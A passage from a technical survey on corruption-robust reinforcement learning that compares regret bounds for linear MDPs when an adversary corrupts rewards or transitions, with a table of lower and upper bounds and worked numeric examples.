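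A learner that does not know the corruption budget C_step can set a tolerance in advance. If C_step stays below the tolerance, the regret bound holds with the tolerance in place of C_step. Otherwise, only the trivial bound of K is guaranteed. A tolerance of √(K log|M|/ED) adds no more to the regret than noise does. With a million episodes and log|M| equal to ED, this tolerance is 1,000, which is enough corruption to disguise the best action of the four-state process 500 times at each step.

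For a learner that has only a fixed dataset, Ye and colleagues prove a lower bound of order Hdε on the loss per episode, where ε is C_step divided by the number of episodes in the dataset.

### When only the rewards are corrupted

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes with Adversarial Corruptions*, consider a strong adversary that falsifies rewards and leaves transitions alone. Their algorithm, DW-LSVI-UCB, runs two regressions. The one for rewards reduces the weight of uncertain observations, to guard against corruption, and the one for transitions reduces the weight of noisy observations. The usual single regression on values would mix corrupted rewards with reliable transitions. The regret is of order

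d²H⁴ log²K/Δ_min + H²dC,

where Δ_min is again the smallest gap and C limits the total reward corruption at each step separately.

The corruption term has one more factor of H than the HdC_step term of CR-OMLE, although corrupted transitions should be more harmful than corrupted rewards. The difference comes from the reward scales. Zhao and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, while CR-OMLE assumes that the rewards of an episode add up to at most 1. Moving to the larger scale multiplies regret by H. It also multiplies a reward corruption budget by H, so a bound in terms of that budget keeps its form. A bound in terms of a transition corruption budget gains a factor of H, because probabilities don't depend on the reward scale and the budget stays the same.

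The next table gives the corruption terms for linear MDPs with rewards of up to 1 at every step, a strong adversary, and a known budget C for each step. Corruption is measured in units of reward for rewards and in total variation for transitions, except that CR-OMLE uses probability ratios. The table omits constants and logarithms.

| What the adversary corrupts | Lower bound | Upper bounds | Size of the lower bound with H = 10, d = 20, C = 50 |
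|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | HdC | HdC (weighted regression on values), H²dC (DW-LSVI-UCB) | 10,000 |
| Transitions | H²dC | H²dC (weighted regression on values, CR-OMLE) | 100,000 |

The lower bound for rewards uses a separate bandit at each step, with d actions, one of which has reward 1. The adversary hides this reward C times at each step, so the average regret is at least H(d − 1)(C + 1)/2. For transitions, the reward for reaching x₂ in the four-state process is 1 at every remaining step. Every factor of d and H in the two lower bounds is therefore necessary against a strong adversary when rewards and transitions can differ from step to step. A transition budget causes H times as much regret as an equal reward budget, as the simulation lemma suggests. The extra H in the bound for DW-LSVI-UCB is avoidable, at least if regret may grow with √K instead of log²K.

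A logarithmic regret bound improves on a √K bound only when K is large. Zhao and colleagues quote dH√(HK) as the best possible rate for linear MDPs without corruption. With H = 10, d = 20 and a smallest gap of 0.1, d²H⁴/Δ_min is 40 million even without its logarithms, and dH√(HK) reaches that value only after 4 billion episodes. They also quote a lower bound of order Hd/Δ_min, which is 2,000 in this example, so the extra factors of d and H³ in the logarithmic bound may not be necessary.

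Corruption adds more regret than noise when a corruption term exceeds dH√(HK). The dimension d cancels in this comparison, so the threshold is √(K/H) for transitions and √(HK) for rewards. With a million episodes of ten steps, the thresholds are about 316 per step for transitions and about 3,160 for rewards. In a tabular problem, the threshold √(K/(SA)) falls as the number of state-action pairs grows, because the regret from noise grows only with √(SA). In a linear MDP with many actions, noise and corruption both add regret proportional to d, so increasing d does not make the problem more sensitive to corruption.
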